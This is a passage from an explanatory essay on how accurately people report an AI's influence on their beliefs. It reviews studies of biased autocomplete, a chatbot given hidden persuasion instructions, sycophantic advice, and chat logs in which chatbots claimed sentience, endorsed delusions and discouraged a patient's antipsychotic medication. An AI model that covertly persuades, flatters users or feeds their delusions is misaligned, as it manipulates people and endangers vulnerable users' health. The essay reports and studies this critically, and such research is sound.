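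In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who wrote with the assistant that favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. The critical assistant moved opinions about as far the other way, and each effect was about 0.2 standard deviations. On average, people with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, so most had not simply let the software write for them.

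Jakesch and colleagues then asked users whether the assistant's suggestions were "reasonable and balanced". Independent raters had judged that 86% of the complete sentences it suggested supported the side the researchers had chosen. Yet only 10% of users who agreed with that side, and 30% of those who did not, said the suggestions were unbalanced. About 34% of users who agreed with that side said the assistant had "inspired or changed my thinking and argument", compared with about 20% of those who did not.

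Four of the same researchers later joined Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University to run two more experiments with 2,582 people in total, published in 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education, according to Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026). One group wrote unaided, and another used an assistant that favoured testing. A third read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing unaided, which showed how far the arguments alone would move people.

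The assistant moved opinions towards its side by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than the list did. Even the 30% or so of users who accepted none of its words ended up closer to its position than people who wrote unaided. This comparison was not randomised, because users chose whether to accept the assistant's words. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accepted none had probably leaned against its position from the start. Self-selection is therefore less likely to explain their shift.

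In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, so that each person's later view could be compared with their earlier one. People who used a biased assistant moved towards its side, while those who wrote unaided did not.

Few users noticed that the AI's autocomplete suggestions had shifted their views. Roughly three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Dolan reports that most users completely disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments.

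Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to establish why opinions changed, but suggested several possible reasons. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or infer their opinions from what they wrote. The assistant's arguments may also be the ones that come to mind when the survey begins. In each case, people would have little reason to suspect the assistant, because they would find the evidence for their opinions in their own essays. The Swedes who accepted altered survey answers and then gave reasons for them were in a similar position.

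### Were the people who denied it wrong?

When a group's views shift on average, any particular member who denies being influenced may still be right. In the 2023 experiment, the favourable assistant raised the share of people who called social media good by ten percentage points. As few as 10 in every 100 users could have produced that difference, and more than 10 in 100 said the assistant had influenced them. Everyone whose view changed could therefore have noticed, in which case those who denied being influenced were right.

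This explanation is harder to accept for the later study. Users moved by nearly half a point on average, but fewer than half of them acknowledged any influence. If only those users had moved, they would have had to move by about a point or more on average, for instance from "not sure" halfway to a definite yes. That is a large shift for one short essay, so many of the people who denied being influenced had probably moved too.

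The wording of the question adds some uncertainty because "inspired or changed my thinking and argument" covers both what people believed and what they wrote. Someone could agree because they had borrowed a good phrase, even if their opinion had stayed the same, or disagree because they had written every sentence themselves, even if their opinion had moved. People who shared the assistant's view accepted more of its suggestions, so the greater influence they reported may reflect how much help they got.

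Jakesch and colleagues also had to rely on participants' memory to decide who had already shared the assistant's view. They asked participants at the end what they had believed before they started, because stating an opinion beforehand might have committed people to it. The assistant had shifted those answers as well, by 14% of a standard deviation. Random assignment should have made the groups' earlier opinions equal on average, so this shift was almost certainly an error of memory. Some users whom the assistant had persuaded seem to have remembered agreeing with it all along, so they would honestly say that it had not changed their minds.

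### Why some warnings fail

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people about the bias in the AI's suggestions before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift in people's views, although both should have if the suggestions work because nobody notices the bias. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that "We told people before, and after, to be careful," and "nothing helped".

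The people who learned of the bias afterwards are the most relevant to whether people can accurately report how an AI changed their beliefs. They knew the assistant had pushed them and could have tried to correct for it, but to do that they would have needed to know how far their views had moved. Someone who rereads an old conversation and sees that a chatbot argued only one side has the same problem.

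Other warnings have worked. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot persuades people less when they are told it intends to persuade them. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found the same when people saw a chatbot as politically biased. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), Vicente and Matute ran experiments set in a medical context and told participants how often an AI's recommendations were wrong. Participants followed fewer incorrect recommendations and picked up less of the AI's bias when this information stressed the risk of error instead of the accuracy rate.

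The successful warnings may have worked because people could act on them. A participant who knows how often a medical recommendation is wrong can recheck the case, and one who knows that a chatbot is arguing for a side can argue back. A writer in the middle of a sentence may be too occupied with her essay to act on a warning. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work if it appeared alongside each suggestion.

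### Eight weeks of ordinary use

The basic income experiment by Velez and colleagues was closer to everyday life than the autocomplete experiments, in which participants did not choose the topic. The researchers recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who first spent four weeks using the study's chatbot for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. For the next eight weeks, participants could talk about whatever they liked and were paid for each week they held at least ten conversations. The covert version of the chatbot was meant to raise basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally.

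The AI had few chances to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the people assigned to it had seen the subject mentioned. The researchers then added suggested conversation topics and an economics news story to everyone's version of the platform. Even so, 40% of the group never saw a mention, and basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

The average shift in opinion was 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.069, so the true average effect could have been close to zero.

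Velez and colleagues checked whether participants noticed the persuasion, but did not ask whether the chatbot had changed their view of basic income. At the end, participants rated how far they agreed that the platform "felt biased" and that it seemed to be trying to persuade them. Users of the covert version agreed slightly more with both statements than users of the ordinary chatbot, by 0.12 and 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also a little less willing to recommend the platform or keep using it.

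Measured in standard deviations, the hidden instructions changed people's impression of the chatbot more than three times as much as they changed people's opinions. This ratio means little by itself, because a standard deviation of suspicion is not comparable to one of political opinion. Still, the result contrasts with the autocomplete studies, in which opinions moved considerably and few people saw any bias. Participants in the chatbot study may have been unusually alert because the consent form had told them they might encounter persuasive information.

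### Why one effect was ten times the other

Half a point on a five-point scale is ten times the 0.05-point shift produced by eight weeks of covert persuasion, and almost exactly the shift Velez and colleagues found after one openly persuasive conversation. So whether the persuasion is hidden or open cannot be the whole explanation.

| Experiment | What participants did | When they gave their views | Average effect |
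|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Wrote about social media with a biased assistant | Same session | About 0.2 standard deviations |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, first experiment | Wrote about standardised testing with a biased assistant | After writing | Nearly 0.5 points out of 5 |
| Velez and colleagues, pilot | Discussed social media, as instructed, with a covertly biased chatbot | During the pilot | 0.17 standard deviations |
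| Velez and colleagues, covert | Used a covertly biased chatbot for their own purposes | After eight weeks | 0.034 standard deviations (0.05 points) |
| Velez and colleagues, open | Had one persuasive conversation about basic income | Immediately afterwards | 0.36 standard deviations (0.49 points) |

The pilot is the most useful comparison because it ran on the same platform during the four weeks before the main experiment. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions either to stress the benefits for mental health or to give both sides. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one, about five times the covert effect on basic income. This is close to what Jakesch and colleagues found on a similar topic with a very different tool. The researchers did not preregister the pilot's analysis,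 but the result suggests that hidden persuasion can work once people are actually discussing the subject.

Few ordinary conversations with the chatbot Claude are about politics. In one week of September 2026, about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and only about 0.51% concerned elections or voting, according to figures from its developer, Anthropic, that Velez and colleagues cite.

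Low exposure accounts for part of the small effect. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those people, the average effect on them was about twice as large:

effect on those reached ≈ 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for the subject received more than twice as many arguments as those whose conversations had offered few, but their views shifted no more. The arguments were probably too slight to have much effect. In a typical conversation that mentioned basic income, the covert chatbot wrote 54 words about it, while the open chatbot wrote 212. In a more conventional experiment, reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across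 Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words over seven turns, and participants gave their opinions immediately afterwards.

Timing also matters because persuasion fades. The pilot's effect fell from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.10 after three weeks, and after about nine weeks it was 0.03 and no longer detectable. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* that between 36% and 42% of a conversation's immediate effect remained after a month. Many people in the covert group had last seen an argument about basic income weeks before the final survey. Among those who had a suitable conversation within a day of the survey, the estimated effect was 0.099 standard deviations. These people were not chosen at random, so the higher figure may reflect other differences between them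 and the rest of the group.

The choice of topic probably does not explain the gap. Velez and colleagues picked basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it comes up naturally in talk about jobs and money. Both features should have helped the covert chatbot, and the researchers expect smaller effects on more divisive issues.

Someone who mostly asks a chatbot for recipes is therefore probably exposed to little political influence that they could fail to notice. Ruth's case is different because she talked about basic income for three months. People who describe a changed mind have often sought out a subject and stayed with it, and the average of 0.034 is weak evidence about them.

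### Flattery that seems objective

A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it flatters users or agrees with them too readily. A study published in *Science* in March 2026 tested how 11 AI models respond to requests for personal advice. The models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026).

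The researchers then had more than 2,400 people discuss personal conflicts with a flattering chatbot or a less agreeable one. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to apologise. But people were equally likely to describe either chatbot as objective.

In an earlier version of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Hidden instructions made one version of the chatbot treat the person's behaviour as justified and the other as unjustified. Compared with users of the other version, users of the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship.

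The second chatbot was critical rather than neutral, so that one-point gap combines the effects of flattery and criticism. It does not show how far flattery would move someone compared with having no conversation. The comments about objectivity are also more striking because both chatbots had been instructed beforehand to take a side. In their written impressions, people mentioned objectivity about equally often for each.

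The flattery was often hard to recognise. One user asked whether they were wrong to have pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. A model called the behaviour "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, thinks people know that chatbots flatter them but don't know that the flattery makes them more self-centred and dogmatic.

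A person in this position might notice that the chatbot influenced her. She could say that she asked an impartial adviser, who helped her see that she had done nothing wrong. Her account would correctly name the chatbot as a cause but misdescribe what it did, because it mostly agreed with her and she took that for advice. An interviewer who asked only whether the chatbot had affected her view would get a truthful yes but wouldn't find out that it had flattered her.

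### Guessing the size of the effect

A few experiments have compared people's own sense of an AI's influence with a measurement of it. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), participants correctly perceived that the gap between their opinions and a chatbot's had narrowed during a conversation, but they perceived much less narrowing than the researchers measured. Because the gap can narrow when either the person or the chatbot shifts, this is only indirect evidence of how well people notice changes in their own views. Participants also rated a chatbot that adapted to them as no more sycophantic than a standard one.

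People were better at noticing an AI's influence in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), which studied AI arguments that drew on participants' personal information. Nobody told participants that the AI was doing this, but they recognised it when the argument referred to their circumstances. They acknowledged its influence, but their rankings still moved. People who considered themselves less expert in the topic reported more influence and were in fact more easily swayed.

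In a similar comparison between groups, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* found that people in the groups the chatbot persuaded less were less likely to call it persuasive. So reports of influence can correctly show which group's views changed more, even when they are wrong about how much. This is little help in judging one person's account, because two people can both say "it influenced me a lot" and mean very different amounts.

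*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes two experiments in which chatbots steered some of the 2,012 participants towards sponsored products. Even when the researchers warned people and labelled the products, only 35.1% correctly identified which products the chatbot had promoted. People the chatbot had actively persuaded stood by their choices as often as everyone else, so asking whether they were happy with the product would not have revealed the influence.

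Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, doubts that experts are better at noticing when an AI has shifted their views. He describes an experiment in which researchers altered the asking prices on property listings. The prices affected experienced estate agents' valuations as much as students', but the agents largely denied it, while the students admitted it. He also cites a study in which participants used ChatGPT to answer law school admission questions. Those who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately.

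Participants in *Annie, Are You Okay?* who rated themselves as more expert did change their views less. Both results can be true, because knowing a subject may help someone resist a weak argument without helping her notice when an argument has changed her mind. An expert who says a chatbot did not influence her may therefore be right more often than a novice who says the same, but her confidence is a poor reason to believe her.

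These experiments provide much less evidence about false attribution. To measure it, researchers would have to ask people whose views an AI system had not changed whether they thought it had. Jakesch and colleagues asked only people with a biased assistant about its influence, because the other participants had no assistant. If 20% of people using a balanced assistant would also have said that it changed their thinking, then the 20% of users who reported influence from an assistant they disagreed with would be no evidence that anyone had noticed the bias.

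Velez and colleagues did have such a comparison for their questions about bias and persuasion, because users of the ordinary chatbot answered them too, so the researchers could subtract the suspicion people feel towards any chatbot. There is no similar comparison for changed opinions, so the best evidence that people credit influences that had no effect comes from older studies, such as those of the Updike readers and the students on the study-skills course.

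### Are these experiments self-report too?

Almost all of these experiments measure opinions by asking people what they think. It may seem inconsistent to use people's answers to show that their accounts are unreliable.

But the participants and Ruth are answering different questions. A participant says only what she thinks of standardised testing now, and the researcher works out the cause by comparing her group with the other one. Ruth has no comparison group, so she tries to work out the cause herself by remembering her old opinion and imagining how the afternoon would have gone without the assistant.

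People also make errors when reporting a present view, but many of these errors cancel out when randomly assigned groups are compared. Suppose a confusing scale leads everyone to mark half a point too high. A group whose true average is 3.4 will report 3.9, and a group whose true average is 3.0 will report 3.5, so the difference is still 0.4. An error cancels out only if it is equally large in both groups.

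A wish to please the researcher may not be. Participants who guess what a study is about may give the answer they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. People who have just used a persuasive AI have more reason to do this than people who have not:

measured difference = causal effect + (demand effect with AI − demand effect without AI)

If AI users in the example above add 0.2 points out of politeness and nobody else does, the measured difference rises from 0.4 to 0.6 points, and politeness accounts for a third of it.

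Jakesch and colleagues took some precautions against participants answering to please the researchers. They did not ask their main question immediately after the writing task, and they later asked participants what they thought the study was about. Only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions, but even that share could account for most of the 10-point difference between the groups. In the group that wrote unaided, 65% did not call social media good. If the same proportion of the 14% would not otherwise have called it good, and all of them did so to please the researchers, they would have added 0.14 × 0.65, or about 9 percentage points.

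It is very unlikely that participants only pretended to be swayed by the assistant. To pretend, they would have needed to know which way it leaned, and most users thought it was balanced. Williams-Ceci and colleagues also hid their main question among unrelated ones. And the people they warned about the assistant's bias had a reason to appear unaffected, yet their views shifted as much as the others' did.

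Open persuasion is more exposed to this problem. The people who had the open conversation about basic income answered the same three questions immediately before and after it. They rated the chatbot 1.55 standard deviations more likely to be trying to persuade them than people who had chatted about autumn did. Many could have guessed what the researchers hoped to see, so some of the 0.36 may be politeness. In that case, open persuasion was less than ten times as effective as the covert kind.

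Follow-up surveys suggest that politeness is not the main explanation for such effects. The conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied were also openly persuasive, and more than a third of their effect remained a month later, when participants had less reason to please a chatbot they had talked to once. However, some participants may have repeated their earlier answers to seem consistent. The fading of the rest of the effect doesn't prove that participants were being polite, because people also forget good arguments.

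## How far do accounts of chatbot-fed delusions match the chat logs?

Researchers cannot ethically try to make people delusional, so to study the most serious accounts they rely on conversations that have already happened. Some people say a chatbot drew them into a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which a user's false beliefs and a chatbot's replies reinforce each other. If they kept the chat log, researchers can compare their account with what they and the chatbot wrote at the time. Many of these people later joined a support group, which could have influenced their accounts but not the messages they had already sent.

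*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the chatbot, 81% of the messages were from conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Nine logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and nine included discussions of whether the AI was sentient.

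### What the logs contain

The researchers read the logs and listed 28 behaviours, such as a user endorsing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. A Google language model then scored how well each message matched each behaviour, using the three previous messages as context. Based on these scores, users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and in 37.5% they said that the user or the user's ideas had grand significance.

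To check the model's labels, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves, with three people judging each one. They measured agreement with kappa statistics, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.613 among the human raters and 0.566 between the model and the raters' majority view. The raters did not see the model's labels, but they had all co-written the study and knew that the logs came from people who had reported harm.

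The model probably marked behaviours as present too often. Half of the 560 messages were picked at random, ten for each behaviour. The model marked the behaviour as present in 49 of these 280 messages, but a majority of the human raters saw it in only 25. The model's accuracy also varied widely between behaviours. When two researchers reread all 133 messages that it had marked as containing violent thoughts, they rejected that label for 51.

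The figure for delusional thinking seems to be less inflated. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used almost the same set of messages, and the model labelled 15.3% of the users' messages delusional. Human raters agreed with 67% of the labels they checked (the model's precision), and the model caught 80% of the messages that the raters considered delusional (its recall). If those rates held throughout the logs, then:

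estimated rate = reported rate × precision ÷ recall = 15.3% × 0.67 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 12.8%

Some of the labels also cover milder statements than their names suggest. Moore and colleagues' examples of claimed sentience include the chatbot message "I believe in you, with every ounce of my soul", which many readers would take as a figure of speech.

These percentages are shares of messages, not of people. One participant supplied 121,415 messages, and the two longest logs make up almost half of the total, while five people supplied a single conversation each. A rate of 15.5% across all messages could therefore be far from the rate in a typical participant's log.

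Even so, the logs show that not all such stories are invented. All 19 people wrote messages that treated the chatbot as sentient, and in 18 of the logs the chatbot claimed emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient. People who say that a chatbot told them it was conscious, or compared them to Einstein, are describing things that chatbots have written.

### Did anyone compare the accounts with the logs?

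Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who said they had been through a delusional spiral. Many had started using a chatbot for practical tasks and gradually turned to it for emotional support, role-play or help with ambitious theories. They said the chatbot strongly validated them, and several came to believe it was alive. Some acted on their new beliefs, for instance by seeking patents. They also reported lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships.

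Two members of this team, Jared Moore and Desmond Ong, also worked on the log study. Moore and colleagues write that they interviewed "many of these same participants" and that "their accounts corroborate their chat logs". They do not explain how they judged the match, how many people they compared, what would have counted as a mismatch, or whether the person making the comparison had already read the logs. *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), a poster about the interviews, describes 60- to 90-minute sessions with participants from an online community, but it does not describe any comparison with logs.

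Without such details, the statement is weak evidence. If a man says that a chatbot called him a genius, a reader who then searches tens of thousands of messages for flattery will almost certainly find some. The search is more informative if the reader can match several men's accounts to their logs without being told which belong together.

Grand theories, sentient machines and romantic attachment appear in both the interviews and the logs. But this similarity between the two groups of people cannot confirm any one person's story, and the interviews also contain interpretations that no log could confirm. One interviewee said the chatbot was "planting seeds of grandiosity". A log could show that it praised him extravagantly, but "grandiosity" is a clinical word that he may have learned afterwards.

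Another interviewee had asked the chatbot to help analyse the spiral. If that person adopted the chatbot's explanation, their account of its influence came partly from the chatbot.

Journalists separately investigated events described in some participants' logs before referring those participants to Moore and colleagues, and their reporting supported the logs' descriptions. This reporting is useful evidence of what people did, such as whether someone really contacted a space agency, but weaker evidence of why they did it.

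### Why 19 matching logs are not a success rate

Moore and colleagues found participants through a survey, personal referrals, journalists and the Human Line Project, a Canadian non-profit that supports people who say AI has harmed them. The survey asked for volunteers to help study whether chatbots could unintentionally cause harm. The researchers then left out logs that were not in English, were hard to process or did not appear to show delusions.

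Leaving out the last group made sense because the researchers wanted to describe delusional spirals, not test whether people's accounts were true. But it guaranteed that every log in the study would support the claim that delusional conversations had taken place. If 40 people say a chatbot fed their delusions and only 20 of their logs contain any sign of it, a study that drops the other 20 will report delusions in all the logs it analyses. It would report the same if 200 people had come forward and 180 of their logs had contained no such sign.

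People also choose whether to share their logs. Someone whose log contradicts their story has less reason to hand it over, while someone who still believes what the chatbot told them sees no harm to report. Others may have suffered badly and deleted their logs. These choices bias the sample in different directions by unknown amounts.

Far more people have given accounts than have shared logs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports that the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports submitted through the organisation's website, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners and others who knew a user. The organisation's chief executive was one of the study's authors, but researchers at King's College London coded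 the reports. They could not verify the reports or confirm any diagnoses.

Clinically experienced raters found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 of the reports. In 50 of those, the writer also clearly described the chatbot validating the beliefs. The chatbot may have done so in many of the others. Morrin and colleagues warn that something missing from a report may still have happened, and people who mistake flattery for objective advice may not think to report it.

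Social isolation was 54 percentage points more common in reports from people who knew a user than in users' own reports, and loss of insight (being unable to recognise that something was wrong) was 38 points more common. The two groups were mostly describing different cases, and the form for relatives and friends asked directly whether the person had become isolated, so the gap doesn't show that users overlook their own isolation. That form did not ask about earlier psychiatric diagnoses. These appeared in only 9% of relatives' and friends' reports, compared with 55% of users' own, so the absence of earlier illness from a relative's report is poor evidence that there was none.

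### One patient's account and his transcript

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a case in which readers can compare the patient's account with the chat log. A man in his 30s went to an emergency department in England after a week of strange behaviour. At a recreational event he had taken about 10 grams of dried magic mushrooms with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and had then slept about five hours in total over six nights. He believed his brain had been rewired and perfected. He had also been talking intensively to ChatGPT, and he gave his doctors a transcript.

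| What the man or his partner reported | What Shah and Morrin found in the transcript |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT affirmed his spiritual awakening | It told him he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment" |
| Its advice influenced his decision to refuse an antipsychotic drug | It discouraged him from taking the drug |
| His partner thought the conversations reinforced and elaborated his beliefs | It supported his grand ideas and suggested ways to promote them |
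| His later statement does not mention any cautious advice | It told him to get enough sleep, not to quit his job without a plan and not to release an unedited recording of his thoughts |

The man's account of what ChatGPT wrote was largely accurate, even though he had been severely ill during the conversation. But he left out the advice that did not fit the story. He also exaggerated slightly when he wrote, after recovering, that he had started "ignoring all advice" from his family, friends and doctors. He had gone to the emergency department voluntarily with his partner and a friend, and he agreed to take the antipsychotic once in hospital. Sociologists heard similar exaggerations from converts.

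The transcript also helps establish the order of events. It begins after he took the drugs, and his first questions were about magic mushrooms and how they could "unleash" his potential. ChatGPT congratulated him on Level 1 after he asked whether he had "completed life". Shah and Morrin found no request for such enthusiastic support, although he could have made one in a conversation they did not see.

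They consider drugs the more likely cause of his illness and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The man's own explanation was fairly close to theirs. He called the episode a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis" and later wrote that technology had amplified a vulnerability he already had.

### Who raised the idea first?

A log is particularly useful for finding out who introduced an idea, which people may misremember. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional, Ms. A, who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through ChatGPT. Her log shows that she asked whether he had left behind an AI version of himself, pressed the chatbot to "unlock" information about him and told it to use "magical realism energy".

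ChatGPT first warned her that it could not replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. It then told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and later that she was "at the edge of something". The summary "ChatGPT told her she could talk to her brother" would be partly right, but would leave out the warning and her part in the conversation.

The delusions in the logs that Moore and colleagues collected began in very different ways. One user asked the chatbot to disregard reality. Another came to believe that they had invented a way of seeing into the future after the chatbot explained some physics incorrectly. A third showed the chatbot articles and other evidence that it was not sentient, but the chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger. "The chatbot fed my delusion" could describe all three cases, but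 it would leave out the first user's request and the third user's attempt to check the belief.

An idea's first mention in a log may not be its origin. The person may have heard it from a friend, read it online, or discussed it in a conversation they did not share. Eight of the 19 logs also came in formats, such as PDF, that did not preserve when each message was sent.

Dated messages can correct a mistaken impression of how long something had been going on. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital after a week of bizarre behaviour. They had confiscated her phone and found thousands of chatbot messages going back three months. In some, the chatbot suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a cold and a mild fever, and doctors investigated possible physical causes.

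It can also be hard to tell from a log when a person began to believe what they were writing. One of the 19 participants started by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters. The messages look like storytelling at first and sincere belief later, but there may be no single message that marks the change.

### Would the person have become deluded anyway?

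Mehta and colleagues tried to work out from the logs whether the chatbots had influenced the users or merely echoed them. They built a statistical model in which every delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades over time. In the model, the user and the chatbot can each influence the other's later messages as well as their own. When they removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model, it fitted the logs much less well.

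In the full model, users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but faded more slowly, and after about two turns it was larger. On average, the largest effect was the chatbot's influence on its own later messages, as it tended to keep endorsing a delusion once it had started.

This is the best available evidence of mutual influence in these conversations, but Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove cause and effect. Their method tests whether the chatbot's messages help to predict what the user writes next. Suppose a man who hasn't slept for three nights writes an excited message that is almost delusional. The chatbot replies in the same excited tone and endorses a wild idea, and his next message is plainly delusional. The chatbot's reply helps to predict his message, but he might have written it anyway.

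The model also uses what people wrote, not how firmly they believed it. If a chatbot kept a man typing about his delusion for six hours, he would write many more delusional messages, even if his conviction never changed.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took passages from 18 of the participants' logs and had newer and older models reply to the same messages. A language model classified the original replies as showing delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming sentience, 86.2% of the time, compared with 15.6% for replies from GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model.

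Part of that gap exists because the researchers chose passages where a chatbot had behaved badly, so almost any new set of replies would look better. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, but when the researchers ran it again, its rate was only 50.3%. The fairer comparison is between 50.3% and 15.6%, which is still a large difference.

So a participant who says "another chatbot would not have told me that" may well be right. But the replay cannot show what he would have done next, because every later message in the log responds to the original chatbot. A more sceptical reply might have calmed him, or he might have argued with it or opened a different app. Mehta and colleagues point out that contradicting delusions often fails.

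Ms. A's case shows how hard the question is to answer, even with a full log and a careful medical history. Before her first episode she had gone 36 hours without sleep and was taking a prescription stimulant. Pierre and colleagues concluded from the log that ChatGPT "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in her delusions. Three months later, after she had stopped her antipsychotic medication, restarted the stimulant and again slept too little, the belief about her brother returned, this time largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, although she was still using it heavily.

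The second episode suggests that she could become deluded without a chatbot encouraging her. It doesn't show that she would have done so the first time, because she had already formed the belief before the second episode, and the first conversations may have made it easier to return to. Many other cases have similar complications. A table of published cases in *Lost in Delusion* (2026) includes a 41-year-old man whose delusions followed long hours of using AI at work, but he had also taken hormone supplements, slept very little and had an earlier psychosis caused by drugs.

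### What psychiatrists' notes add

Researchers can find cases in medical records without waiting for people to volunteer. Sidse Godske Olsen and two colleagues in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", according to Aarhus University's *New research*. The search found 181 notes about 126 patients, PsyPost reports. Two of the researchers read the notes independently and discussed disagreements. They identified 38 patients whose chatbot use might have had harmful consequences, including 11 whose delusions appeared to have worsened.

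The review's main advantage over the log study is that its 38 patients did not come from a support group or a newspaper. But the review is a poor way to check people's accounts, because a psychiatrist usually learns about a patient's chatbot use from the patient or a relative. A note such as "ChatGPT confirmed his paranoia" may only record what one of them told the psychiatrist. The researchers say their review does not demonstrate a direct causal link.

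The number is also a poor measure of how common such harm is, because doctors recorded chatbot use only if it came up and seemed worth writing down. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, thinks there are many more cases, and that growing awareness among staff explains part of the increase in such notes.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at one American medical centre. They found 28 in whom chatbot use appeared to have worsened psychosis. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these cases, and that it had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

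Seventeen of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, but 25 had a history of taking psychiatric medication. A patient who correctly says he had never been psychotic before he used ChatGPT may therefore still have been ill before then. Bergson and colleagues also worked from notes, and they call for studies that follow patients over time and include their chat logs.

### Transcripts in court

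In November 2025, two American legal groups, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI. According to Moore and colleagues, the allegations included dependence, addiction, delusions and suicide. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* counts five wrongful death lawsuits against AI companies and at least 14 deaths that people have linked to delusional spirals. These allegations and reported links do not show that a chatbot caused any of the deaths.

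Transcripts and testimony can support different parts of such a case. In the lawsuit by the Californian who alleges that ChatGPT told him he was Jesus, a complete transcript could settle whether ChatGPT wrote that. He and people who knew him could testify about how he behaved, and his medical records could help date his manic episode.

When a user has died, the transcript may have to replace their own account. One of the 19 people in the log study died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot. Relatives can describe what they saw, but they may not have known about the conversations until they read them.

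Both sides in a lawsuit can also choose their excerpts. One lawyer could quote the congratulations on reaching enlightenment from the transcript that Shah and Morrin studied, and another could quote the advice to get some sleep. Both quotations would be genuine, but a judge would need the surrounding messages, and preferably the whole log, to see which kind of reply was typical.

In some transcripts, the chatbot appears to confess. In July 2025, the Wall Street Journal ran an article, cited by Pierre and colleagues, headlined "He had dangerous delusions. ChatGPT admitted it made them worse." A transcript is good evidence that the chatbot wrote such a message but very poor evidence that the message is true, because a chatbot cannot observe what the user would have believed without it, and one that readily agrees with its users may also agree when they blame it.

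## How accurately do people report their dependence on AI?

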